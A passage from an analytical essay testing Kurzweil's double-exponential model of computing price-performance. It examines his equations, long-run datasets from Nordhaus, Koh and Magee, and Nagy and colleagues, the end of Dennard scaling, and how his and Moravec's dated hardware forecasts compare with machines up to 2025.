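In 1900 the power (20.40/6.00)^0 equals 1, so S is 10^(6 − 11), or one calculation every 100,000 seconds. In 2000 it is 10^(20.4 − 11), or about 2.5 billion calculations a second. Because the year appears in an exponent within an exponent, this is a true double exponential. Its growth rate is

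0.169 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) a year,

and dividing 0.693 by that rate gives the doubling time: 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000. The doubling time halves every 57 years. So even on Kurzweil's own curve, acceleration is slow, and someone who watched computing for only a decade would have trouble detecting it.

The formula closely matches the middle of the 1999 data. For 1975 it gives 10,500 calculations per second, and the figure for the Altair 8800, an early home computer, is 10,600. The later machines fall well below the formula's curve, which is 11 times too high for the Macintosh II of 1987 and six times too high for the Pentium II of 1998. From the Altair to the Pentium II, price-performance in the table doubled every 1.7 years on average, compared with every 1.4 years on the curve.

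A change of unit may explain this. From 2000 on, Kurzweil's graph counts the kind of calculation a neural network performs for each connection. He estimated that special hardware could do these calculations at least 100 times more cheaply than a conventional processor, an advantage he equated to about six years of progress. A smooth curve drawn through additions in 1975 and neural-network calculations after 2000 will run too high in between, and part of its upward bend will come from the change of unit.

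### What the equations need in order to accelerate

In 2001 Kurzweil introduced his equations as a model of how technology fosters its own next generation. The appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, has the clearer version. V is computing power per unit of cost and W is world knowledge, as in Moravec's equations of 1999, but the relation between them is different:

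V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

Computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power. The second equation is design feedback with nothing else added. Putting V = c₁W into it gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

This is plain exponential growth, which Kurzweil in 2001 called "a regular Moore's Law". Growth stays exponential however strong the feedback is. If better design software doubles c₂, the doubling time halves and then stays constant.

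To get the bend, Kurzweil adds spending on computing, N, which he assumes grows exponentially on its own:

N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV.

Substituting for N and V gives dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)·W. Dividing by W and integrating then leads to

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)],

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. (The appendix omits the −1, which changes only the meaning of W₀.) The growth rate of W is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), and it increases only because spending does. If spending stays constant, c₄ is zero and the plain exponential returns. In Kurzweil's own model, therefore, computers that help to design computers do not by themselves make progress accelerate.

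Growing budgets alone don't produce faster-than-exponential growth either. If computers contribute nothing to design, then dW/dt = c₂N, and knowledge grows exponentially, at the same rate as spending.

That result depends on V = c₁W, which *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* calls conservative because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. Moravec had represented this multiplication with V = exp(W). Kurzweil's other assumptions then lead to different curves:

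| Assumption about design and spending | If V = c₁W | If V = exp(W) |
|---|---|---|
| Design feedback, constant spending | Exponential | Infinite at a finite date |
| Growing spending, no design feedback | Exponential | Double exponential |
| Design feedback and growing spending | Double exponential | Infinite at a finite date |

If innovations do multiply, an industry whose engineers never used computers could still produce a double exponential by growing. A good fit between Kurzweil's curve and the data would therefore not show that using computers to design computers sped up progress, even with perfect measurements of every machine on the chart.

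The equations also leave out half of what Kurzweil describes in words. He writes that cheaper computing attracts more money, but in the model spending (N) grows on a fixed schedule regardless of price-performance (V). If N were proportional to V, dW/dt would be proportional to W² and W would become infinite at a definite date. He gets a double exponential by treating spending as an outside trend. In the appendix he supports this by pointing to the economy's long-run growth, which he thinks returns to its path after every recession, including the Great Depression.

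The model has a more serious problem when compared with the fitted curve. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending, and on the curve, the growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 in a century. Spending should therefore have risen by the same factor, or 1.2 percent a year. The appendix puts the resources available for computing at about a trillion dollars a year, so the model implies spending of nearly $300 billion in 1900, when the machines on the chart were calculators and tabulators.

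Real spending on computing must have grown far more than that. If so, each extra dollar bought less acceleration than the model assumes, perhaps because each improvement was harder to find than the one before. Hanson had made that objection in 1998. Kurzweil's equations have no term for rising difficulty. The omission doesn't show in his forecasts because he took his dates from the fitted formula and never measured N.

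### The mistake of 2001

The 2001 essay has the same starting equations but solves them incorrectly. It gives the result with growing spending as

V = Cₐ·(C_b^(C_c·t))^(C_d·t)

and calls it a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals Cₐ·C_b^(C_c·C_d·t²), an exponential in t squared. Its growth rate rises by the same amount every year, whereas in a double exponential it rises by the same percentage.

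Over a short period, a growth rate that rises by equal amounts is easy to confuse with one that rises by equal percentages. If both are matched to the rates that Kurzweil's formula gives for 1900 and 2000, the doubling time in 2050 is 10.7 months in the first case and 7.8 months in the second. Growth is faster than exponential in both cases, and the numbers stay finite.

The error did not affect the 2001 forecasts, because the separate formula that Kurzweil fitted to the data was a correct double exponential. The appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) corrects the faulty solution. In the book's acknowledgements, Kurzweil thanks Paul Linsay for a thorough review of the mathematics and lists Moravec among the expert readers.

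### Knowledge as a network

The appendix gives a second argument for double exponential growth that does not involve spending. It first considers faster growth. If knowledge, W, grows at a rate dW/dt equal to C^W with C above 1, or to W raised to any power above 1, it becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil rejects these equations because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy, and because the trends so far fit a double exponential.

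The objection about finite resources would also rule out a double exponential and even an ordinary exponential, since both eventually pass any limit that matter and energy might set, though the ordinary exponential does so later. The appeal to the data is the better argument, but the curves are hard to tell apart in the data.

In place of those equations, Kurzweil proposes

dW/dt = W + W ln W.

The first term represents the ordinary feedback, and the second a network effect. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had suggested that the value of a network with n members is proportional to n². Kurzweil thinks this is too high, because if the Internet doubles in size, its value to any one user increases but doesn't double. He assumes that the value to each user is proportional to log n, so the total is proportional to n log n. Knowledge would then grow faster as there is more of it to connect.

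Moravec had solved the same equation in 2003, and the solution is a double exponential. The appendix prints it as W = exp(e^t), mistakenly omitting the first W, but the growth is still double exponential.

Here feedback alone is enough to make knowledge grow faster and faster, without any extra money. But Kurzweil doesn't explain why knowledge should behave like the members of a network. The analogy describes people who benefit from being able to reach one another, and he applies it to the growth rate of the whole stock of knowledge. He writes that the logarithm "can be shown" to be reasonable, but he doesn't give the argument.

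The logarithm also makes the equation depend on the unit of knowledge, which he leaves undefined. Suppose growth in 1900 matched his fitted curve. If the knowledge of 1900 counts as one unit, the doubling time halves every four years. If it counts as about 370,000 units, the doubling time halves every 57 years, as it does on the curve. Without a way to measure W, one could make the network effect as strong or as weak as needed to fit the data.

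Kurzweil's idea of the Singularity fits his preference for finite curves. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than people and a thousand times faster, who would do a millennium of work in a year and use it to become faster still. Progress would appear infinite to people, but he insisted in 2001 that growth rates would stay finite and that there would be no mathematical break.

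### The dated forecasts

To turn price-performance into dates for brain-equivalent hardware, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1999 and 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

That is about 200 times Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS, if an instruction and a calculation are roughly comparable. By 2005 Kurzweil had lowered his own estimate to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he considered enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would need 10¹⁹.

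| Forecast | 1999 book | 2001 essay | 2005 book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain estimate, calculations per second | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ |
| A supercomputer matches one brain | About 2010 | By 2010 | By 2010 |
| $1,000 of computing matches one brain | About 2020; 2025 for an ordinary PC | About 2020 in the text, 2023 from the curve | About 2020 in the text, 2023 from the curve |
| $1,000 matches a thousand brains | About 2030 | By 2030 | – |
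| One cent matches one brain | – | 2037 | 2037 |
| $1,000 matches all human brains | – | 2049 | 2049 |
| One cent matches all human brains | – | 2059 | – |

In the 1999 book, Kurzweil also forecast that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second in 2009. He expected $1,000 of computing to match the brains of the US population in 2048 and a trillion human brains in 2060. These later dates assume that the computing power $1,000 buys doubles every year from 2020. At that rate, $1,000 would match all ten billion human brains in 2053, so the change to a double exponential brought that date forward by only four years.

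Kurzweil's 1999 book gives two prices for one brain's worth of computing in 2019, $1,000 in the table of contents and $4,000 in the chapter itself. The chapter's price agrees with his arithmetic. He started from $2,000 of neural-network chips, which performed 2 billion connection calculations per second in 1997. After 22 yearly doublings, $4,000 would buy 1.7 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, close to a brain's capacity, and $1,000 would buy about a fifth of that capacity. His calculation for 2020 also uses the $2,000 starting price. For $1,000, the same calculation reaches a brain's capacity in 2021.

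Kurzweil's 2020 date depends more on the kind of calculation than on the price. It is for hardware built to simulate neural networks. He got 2025 when he applied the same method to an ordinary personal computer, but he preferred 2020 because he expected most computing to use neural networks by then.

The later texts keep dates that don't match their formula. In 2001 Kurzweil repeated that personal computers would reach the capacity of a brain around 2020, although the curve in the same essay gives 2023. He also repeated that $1,000 would buy the equivalent of a thousand brains by 2030, but the curve gives about 140. In the main text of the 2005 book, as quoted by the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), $1,000 buys the capacity of a brain "by around 2020", while the appendix gives 2023 again.

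Kurzweil halved his brain estimate in 2005, but on the fitted curve this moves the date of the $1,000 machine by less than a year, from late 2023 to late 2022. Even the thousandfold increase to 10¹⁹ would delay it only until about 2031. The forecast therefore depends less on neuroscience than on the assumption that the curve continues.

The dates in the 2020s also depend little on acceleration. If price-performance had followed the curve until 2000 and then kept doubling every 1.2 years, $1,000 would have bought 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2026 instead of late 2022. Matching one brain close to Kurzweil's date would therefore be weak evidence about whether growth was accelerating. Acceleration matters much more for later dates, because at that constant rate $1,000 of computing would not match all human brains until about 2066.

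The best-known date, 2045 for the Singularity, comes from a calculation about total capacity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, so the machines produced in one year have

10¹² dollars ÷ 10³ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second.

This equals Kurzweil's estimate for the capacity of all living human brains. He projected that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's production would have a billion times the capacity of those brains. He thought only the later milestone would be a profound enough change. AI Impacts points out that it is unclear why the threshold should be a billion. The prices also disagree with the appendix, whose curve reaches 10¹⁷ by 2026 and 10²⁶ only in 2049.

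Kurzweil thought machine intelligence would need software as well as hardware. He expected researchers to get that software by scanning the brain and copying its methods, and he thought their knowledge of the brain was also growing exponentially. AI Impacts notes that he never compared the pace of that progress with the pace of hardware improvement, so he didn't show that the software and hardware would be ready at the same time.

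Kurzweil was just as definite about the end of Moore's law. In 1999 he wrote that it would end by 2020, because transistor insulators would be only a few atoms thick and makers could not shrink them further. In 2001 he wrote that it would end no later than 2019. He expected the sixth paradigm to be circuits built in three dimensions, perhaps from carbon nanotubes, tiny tubes that can act as wires or transistors. The 1999 book describes nanotube lattices as common in computers by 2019.

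This forecast tests the law in a way that the brain dates don't. If Moore's law ended around 2019 and price-performance kept improving at least as fast as before, Kurzweil's account of successive paradigms would have held a fifth time. He wrote that the next technology would take over "without missing a beat", so a long slowdown between paradigms would be evidence against his account even if progress later recovered.

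## First tests against long-run computing data, 2001 to 2013

Kurzweil's fitted curve bends upward all the way from 1900. The economist William Nordhaus, who was studying productivity rather than the singularity, found that performance over the same century was nearly flat until the mid-1940s, then turned sharply and climbed steeply. In an early draft of *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2001) estimated that performance had improved between one and five trillionfold since 1900, but perhaps tenfold in the whole century before the Second World War.

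The draft gives average growth since 1940 as 55 percent a year, and the 2007 article gives 45 percent since 1945. These are probably the same finding, because the article uses logarithmic rates, and a logarithmic rate of 45 percent equals ordinary growth of 57 percent a year.

### A corner in the 1940s

Nordhaus calculated the cost of using each machine by adding running costs to interest and depreciation, each charged at 10 percent a year, and assuming 2,000 hours of use a year. To estimate growth rates, he fitted a line to the logarithm of the cost of computing, using 235 observations, and let its slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that.

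| Period | Fall in cost, percent a year (logarithmic) | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | More than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8 | 1.1 years |

The rate before 1945 is smaller than its margin of error. Nordhaus also tested each year in turn as the breaking point and found that 1944 fit best, though neighbouring years fit almost as well.

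After 1945, Nordhaus's figures look little like a smooth acceleration. Kurzweil's formula gives a doubling time that shrinks from 2.2 years in 1950 to 1.5 in 1980. In Nordhaus's figures, the doubling time lengthens over those decades, then drops below a year after 1985. The changes of 1945 and 1985 are clearly larger than the noise. The slowing between them is less certain, and Nordhaus could not explain it.

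Both clear breaks fall close to a change in how he measured speed, which is a reason to doubt them. He rated machines by addition time until about 1944. After that he used instruction counts and a formula by Kenneth Knight of RAND that also allows for memory and input-output time, and from 1984 he had benchmark programs. But a change of measure shifts a curve up or down once and cannot keep it climbing for 60 years. Addition speed alone also grew at nearly the same rate as his index between 1900 and 1978. The break in the 1940s is therefore real, even though he considered the prices and speeds of only 12 machines from before 1940 reasonably reliable.

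The evidence for a break in 1985 is a little weaker. For 1992 to 2002, Nordhaus's index gives a growth rate of 62 percent, while WorldBench, a computer magazine's set of tests, gives 52 percent. Two benchmarks supposed to measure much the same thing differed by 14 percentage points on one group of 30 machines, and Nordhaus never found out why. But even 52 percent is higher than the rate in any decade between 1945 and 1985.

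### Punched cards and disks on one line

*A functional approach for studying technological progress*, by Koh and Magee at MIT, classified devices by what they do rather than how they work. The first part (2006) covers information technology and the second (2008) energy. For information technology, they tracked storage, transmission and transformation by one measure of performance and one of cost each, giving six series, such as calculations per second and calculations per second per dollar. A punched card and a magnetic disk belong in the same series because both store information.

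Koh and Magee found exponential growth of 19 to 37 percent a year over more than a century, with no sign of levelling off. If these are logarithmic rates, the doubling times range from 1.9 to 3.6 years. Energy technologies such as batteries and engines improved by only 3 to 13 percent a year. Koh and Magee attribute the gap to modularity, since engineers can split an information system into parts and improve each one separately, whereas the parts of an energy system have to change together. Moravec had similarly argued in 1976 that a design problem becomes manageable if it breaks into subassemblies. But modularity would not explain why computing should improve at an increasing rate.

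They had assumed a constant growth rate in order to measure it. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, took the same six series and tested that assumption. Their main equation, for performance y at time t, is

log y = (1/λ) · log(1 + λ(α + βt)).

As λ approaches zero, this becomes log y = α + βt, an ordinary exponential. A positive λ gives slower growth, and a negative λ gives a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. The growth rate is β·y^(−λ), so this is Moravec's equation of 2003 with the exponent left open. A λ of −0.1 corresponds to his exponent of 1.1. With that value, the doubling time gets about 25 days shorter every year until it reaches zero.

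Nagy and colleagues also accounted for the correlation between errors in neighbouring years. A machine that beats the trend by a wide margin keeps the record above the trend for some time, so treating those years as independent overstates the evidence.

They rejected the simple exponential because λ was below zero by a statistically significant amount in all six series. They did not take the dates at which the fitted curves would reach infinity seriously, because the margins of error were too wide.

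They then tried two other curves, Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of plain exponentials joined at a corner, with the year of the corner fitted to the data. They compared the curves using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter. The pair of exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, while the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small to rank the three curves, although they give very different forecasts.

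Nagy and colleagues had therefore shown that doubling times were shorter at the end of the record than at the beginning, but not that they kept getting shorter.

### How a corner turns into a curve

Suppose a technology doubles every 20 years until 1940 and every two years after that, so its growth accelerates only once. An analyst with one observation every 20 years uses least squares to fit a parabola to the data on a logarithmic chart.

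| Year | Actual doublings since 1900 | Doublings on the smooth curve | Actual doubling time over the next 20 years | Doubling time on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0 | −0.3 | 20 years | 23 years |
| 1920 | 1 | 0.6 | 20 years | 5.3 years |
| 1940 | 2 | 4.3 | 2 years | 3.0 years |
| 1960 | 12 | 11.0 | 2 years | 2.1 years |
| 1980 | 22 | 20.5 | 2 years | 1.6 years |
| 2000 | 32 | 33.0 | – | – |

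The curve accounts for 98.9 percent of the variation, against 90 percent for a straight line. Its doubling time shrinks in every period, as if progress were always speeding up. Its worst error is in 1940, when it is five times too high. An error of that size is easy to miss in real data, because two computers on Kurzweil's chart that were released a year apart differ by a factor of 36. The error matters only when someone extends the curve, which by 2020 is about 80 times too high.

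Amaya and Magee (2008), in *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport*, found that a single exponential fitted a century of wireless data speeds poorly, accounting for 65 percent of the variation. When they split the data at 1979, an exponential fitted each part well, with growth of 5 percent a year before the break and 51 percent a year after it. They attribute the break to the cellular network, which divides a region into small cells.

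Nagy and colleagues were wary of breaks in the trend and, unlike Nordhaus, declined to treat their break years as technological revolutions. They pointed out that a forecaster who allows two trends has no reason to rule out a third. That is a fair objection to forecasting with a broken line, but it applies equally to the smooth curves, since using them means assuming that no break will come. The 1940s break can also be explained without curve fitting, because relays and vacuum tubes replaced gears in that decade.

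If the century's acceleration was mostly one jump around 1945, computers designing computers did not cause it, because there were practically no computers to help with design at the time. Supporters of design feedback therefore need to find acceleration within the electronic era, where the best candidate is the jump of 1985.

### Which machines go on the chart

Nordhaus used every machine for which he could find a price and a speed. Koh and Magee fitted only record-holders, machines that no earlier machine had beaten, and Nagy and colleagues followed them. With this method, researchers with patchy historical data need to find only the best machines, and large numbers of poor machines don't lower the average.

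But the best machine on record for a given year depends on how many machines the researcher has examined. Suppose machines on sale at the same time typically differ from the average by a factor of three. The best of three machines will then be about 2.5 times as good as the average one, and the best of 30 about nine times as good. A researcher who finds three machines for 1980 and 30 for 1990 will record an extra gain of nearly fourfold that comes only from the larger sample. If the typical machine doubled in value every two years over that decade, the best machines would seem to double in value every 17 months. This error is trivial against a trillionfold gain over a century, but it can create an apparent acceleration over ten years. More complete data on recent machines would push the error in that direction.

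The fastest machines are not the best value. Nordhaus calculated that IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer, listed at $50 million in 2002, cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell personal computer of 2004. A chart that mixes the fastest machines with the best-value ones will move up and down depending on which kind the author chose.

Over short periods the choice may matter less than this suggests. The world's fastest supercomputer in November 2006 was 4,700 times faster than the one in June 1993. Nordhaus thought this growth was faster than what he had found among small computers, but he was comparing an ordinary annual growth rate of 87 percent with logarithmic rates. The top speed doubled every 1.1 years, the same doubling time he found for price-performance after 1995.

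### Kurzweil and his critics

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, rejected exponentials of every kind. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, whose growth rate depends on both the growth already achieved and the growth still to come. Early on, an S-curve is nearly indistinguishable from an exponential. When the S-curve reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, the exponential is 15 percent above it, a gap Modis considers visible.

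Modis adds that a process below about a tenth of its ceiling cannot yet have had a serious effect on society. A trend that is already changing the world should therefore have only about a tenfold increase left, far too little for a singularity. Computing fits this rule poorly, because computers were surely having a serious effect by 1985, and at Nordhaus's rates their price-performance rose about a millionfold over the next 21 years.

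According to Modis, Kurzweil accepted that his exponentials would eventually turn into S-curves, but put the turn so far in the future, after the Singularity, that it made no practical difference. Modis answered Kurzweil's succession of paradigms by arguing that a series of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish when growth will level off. For transistor counts, Modis got a date by requiring his curve to reach a ceiling by the late 2020s, at no more than eight times the level at the time, so the curve's good fit is not evidence for the ceiling.

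Past chip data show how wrong such a fit can be. In *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, Magee (2008) fitted an S-curve to the few data points Moore had in 1965. The fitted ceiling was below 10,000 components per chip, but by 2008 the industry had reached about a billion.

Modis's criticism of the statistics is stronger. Kurzweil supported his exponential fits with the correlation coefficient, which can be close to 1 even when a curve has the wrong shape. It would be close to 1 for the smooth curve in the example above.

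Ilkka Tuomi questioned whether computing had grown exponentially at all. According to the economist Arnold Kling's summary, Tuomi found that most versions of Moore's law overstate the pace, and that the true doubling time may be closer to three years than to 18 months. Kurzweil replied that Tuomi's view was inconsistent with two computers Kurzweil had used himself. The first, at MIT in 1967, ran at a quarter MIPS and cost several million dollars, while a recent one ran at 1,000 MIPS and cost $2,000.

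Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, concluded that Tuomi and Kurzweil were arguing from different meanings of "exponential". Tuomi used the word strictly and had never claimed that progress was linear, while Kurzweil used it loosely. Kurzweil's example does count against a three-year doubling time for price-performance. If the old computer cost $3 million and he bought the new one in 2003, the doubling time was about 1.6 years, although comparing two machines gives only an average.

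### Clock speeds stop rising

While this dispute was going on, Dennard scaling broke down and clock speeds stalled. The explanation starts from a formula that the computer architect John Hennessy (2020) gives for the power a transistor uses:

power = frequency × C × V²,

where C is capacitance, roughly the charge needed to switch the transistor per volt, and V is the voltage. Suppose engineers shrink a transistor's length and width by a factor of 1.4. Its area halves, so twice as many fit on the chip. Capacitance and voltage each fall by a factor of 1.4, and the frequency can rise by the same factor. Power per transistor is then 1.4 × (1/1.4) × (1/1.4)², or about half. Twice as many transistors at half the power each produce the same heat as before, and they run 40 percent faster.

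This worked only as long as the voltage kept falling. By the early 2000s it could hardly fall further, because transistors built for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With the voltage fixed, the same step leaves power per transistor unchanged and doubles the heat from each square millimetre. A few such steps would have made chips too expensive to cool, so manufacturers held clock speeds down and added cores.

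According to a textbook by Hennessy and David Patterson, the performance of a single processor grew about 25 percent a year before the mid-1980s, about 52 percent a year from then until 2003, and no more than 22 percent a year afterwards. The doubling time fell from 3.1 years to 1.7, then rose to at least 3.5. On this measure, the faster growth that began in the mid-1980s lasted less than two decades. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives similar figures, with growth above 50 percent a year until about 2004 and slower growth afterwards.

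Extra cores make up for only part of the loss. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, adding cores can never make it more than ten times faster. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, is one of Hennessy's reasons for saying that the easy gains from adding processors had ended as well.

Other measures carried on, as the comparison by Muehlhauser and Rieber shows.

| Measure | Before | After |
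|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Exponential growth | Stalled from 2004 |
| Performance of one processor | 52 percent a year | At most 22 percent a year from 2003 |
| Capacity of a memory chip | Doubled every 1.5 years | Every two years from 1998, then once between 2006 and 2010 |
| Transistors per chip | Exponential growth | Exponential growth |
| MIPS per dollar | Exponential growth | Exponential growth up to 2014 |

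Kurzweil had always emphasised price-performance, so the stall did not refute his main claim. But in a 2005 chart he had used a 2002 industry forecast to extend the trend in clock speed to 2016, and actual speeds fell far short.

It is harder to establish that price-performance escaped a slowdown than the last row suggests. Koomey (2011) found that the performance of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009, but one line fitted through 34 years can easily hide a slowdown in the last five. Estimates of price declines also differ widely. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) estimated that processor prices, adjusted for quality, fell 42 percent a year from 2009 to 2013, which means that a dollar bought twice as much every 15 months. The official American index, which follows the pattern of Intel's posted prices, fell 6 percent a year, a rate at which doubling takes 11 years.

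### Looking for the effect of design software

None of these studies separates the effect of computer-aided design from the effects of other changes. Nordhaus collected prices and speeds, and Koh and Magee collected performance records. Neither dataset includes how long a machine took to design, how many engineers worked on it or what software they had.

Hennessy and Patterson credit the faster growth after the mid-1980s to better ideas about how to organise a processor. Before then, they write, growth had come largely from improvements in the underlying technology. Design software may have made the new ideas practical, since a more elaborate processor is harder to lay out and check by hand. The timing of the 1985 break is also consistent with design feedback. Intel's first processor designed with logic synthesis came out that year, and Moravec dates engineers' move from drafting boards to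 workstations to the same decade. Hennessy and Patterson give no estimate of how much design software contributed.

The market was growing at the same time. According to the National Research Council, each cheaper class of computer attracted more users, and larger production runs then lowered the cost of each machine. Nordhaus estimated that computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000, and that the share of calculating machines in 1900 was about a twentieth of the 1945 level. The share alone therefore rose roughly 460-fold from 1900 to 2000, compared with the 3.4-fold rise in spending that Kurzweil's equations require.

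Chip prices can also fall without any change in technology, when makers accept smaller profits. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, tried to explain why chip prices fell so fast in the late 1990s and more slowly after 2001. A chart of computing per dollar combines the effects of changing profit margins with those of engineering improvements.

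In an appendix, Nagy and colleagues show that faster-than-exponential growth can arise without any feedback from computers. They assume that an innovation needs many separate advances and arrives when the last of them is ready. Depending on how the waiting times vary, growth in performance is exponential, slower than exponential or faster than exponential. The faster case requires a final date by which every advance is certain to have arrived. Performance becomes infinite on that date, so the model comes close to assuming the result it is meant to explain.

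Magee had the kind of figures on research effort that Hanson asked for in 1998. Research spending on integrated circuits rose from $125 million in 1965 to $28 billion in 2004. Consumer prices rose about sixfold over those years, so real spending grew nearly fortyfold. Magee put the average rate of progress at about 35 percent a year. If the rate stayed near that average, each doubling at the end of the period took almost 40 times as much research as one at the beginning.

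Magee thought spending was mostly an effect of progress, because better chips bring in revenue and firms put part of it into research. He pointed to drug companies, which spent $51 billion on research in 2004 although, by his measure, their products improved less than 1 percent a year. That comparison shows that money can't make a slowly improving technology improve quickly, but it leaves open whether chips would have improved as quickly on the 1965 budget.

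The rising cost of each doubling fits Hanson's objection that design tasks had been getting harder, though the cost might have risen even more without design software. But engineers in 2004 had far better computers and design programs than engineers in 1985, and improvement in single-processor performance still slowed.

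## The dated forecasts against hardware up to 2026

Single processors improved more slowly after 2003, but Moravec and Kurzweil had based their dates on price-performance, and most of those dates have now passed. The table compares their forecasts and Vinge's with actual machines. Every quantity is in operations per second, except in the rows on intelligence and Moore's law. The table treats instructions, calculations and floating-point operations as equal.

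| Author | Year | Forecast | Date | Measured | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 10¹³ for about $1,000 | 2030 | 8 × 10¹³ at 32 bits in 2023 | Met early |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | – | Open |
| Moravec | 1998 | More than 10¹⁴ on a supercomputer | About 2008 | 10¹⁵ in 2008 | Met |
| Moravec | 1998 | 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | 2020s | 1.75 × 10¹⁴ at eight bits in late 2025 | Roughly met for speed, far off for memory |
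| Kurzweil | 1999 | 10¹² for $1,000 | 2009 | Over 10¹² on a graphics card in 2008 | Met, if the card counts |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ on a supercomputer | About 2010 | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ in 2010 | Two to three years late |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 10¹⁶ on a supercomputer | By 2010 | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ in 2010 | One year late |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ for $4,000 | 2019 | 7 × 10¹⁴ at eight bits in late 2025 | Missed |
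| Kurzweil | 2001 | End of Moore's law | By 2019 | Transistors still shrinking in 2024 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | About 2020 or 2023 | 1.75 × 10¹⁴ at eight bits in late 2025 | Missed |

As of 2026, Vinge's forecast window has four years left. In *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a lecture, Vinge (2010) wrote that he still expected the event on his original schedule. Hardware figures cannot settle a forecast about intelligence, and can only show whether the warning sign Vinge gave in 1993, a levelling-off in the early 2000s, appeared. The result is ambiguous, since clock speeds stalled while price-performance kept growing, but more slowly.

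### Supercomputers nearly kept to the schedule

Moravec wrote in 1998 that the largest machines were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain, and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. IBM's Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in June 2008, ten times his estimate.

Kurzweil's supercomputer forecasts were harder to meet because he thought the brain was more powerful. China's Tianhe-1A led the November 2010 TOP500 list with 2.57 petaflop/s, about a quarter of the 10¹⁶ he had specified in 2005. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ a year later. Tianhe-2 passed his earlier, larger figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ in June 2013.

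These speeds are for 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than Kurzweil needed. Tianhe-1A had a peak of 4.7 petaflop/s, and its processors ran about twice as fast on 32-bit numbers. By that more lenient standard, the 2005 forecast was almost exactly right.

Kurzweil's shorter forecasts had already slipped somewhat. In 2001 he cited a projection that IBM's Blue Gene would reach 10¹⁵ calculations a second by 2005. In August 2005 he put the machine at 10¹⁴, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005). In an interview, *Kurzweil, Ray*, he estimated the brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶. If the lowest estimate is right, a supercomputer had matched the brain by 2005.

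A supercomputer's speed depends on its budget as well as on the price of computing, so a government can get a faster machine by spending more. Growth has still slowed. The speed of the fastest machine doubled every 1.1 years up to November 2006 and every 1.5 years from then until June 2026. LineShine is 220 times as fast as the speed Kurzweil specified in 2005, but at every precision TOP500 lists, it falls short of the 10¹⁹ he gave for a detailed simulation.

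### What $1,000 bought at the end of 2025

The forecasts of how much computing $1,000 will buy are a better test of the curve, since nobody can meet them by spending more. Epoch AI has the most useful recent data. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divides the total performance of all the AI chips sold, across 24 models, by what buyers paid in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that sell in larger numbers therefore count for more.

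Its unit is the bit-operation, which counts each operation once for every bit in the length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does a trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores the same as one that does two trillion on eight-bit numbers. This removes most of the false progress from switching to shorter numbers.

On this measure, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. The trend over the 12 quarters is growth of 49 percent a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's margin of error for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years.

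For eight-bit numbers, $1,000 therefore bought

1.4 × 10¹² ÷ 8 × 1,000 = 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

Kurzweil's formula for 2025 gives

10^(6.00 × 3.4^1.25 − 11.00) = 10^16.7, or about 5 × 10¹⁶.

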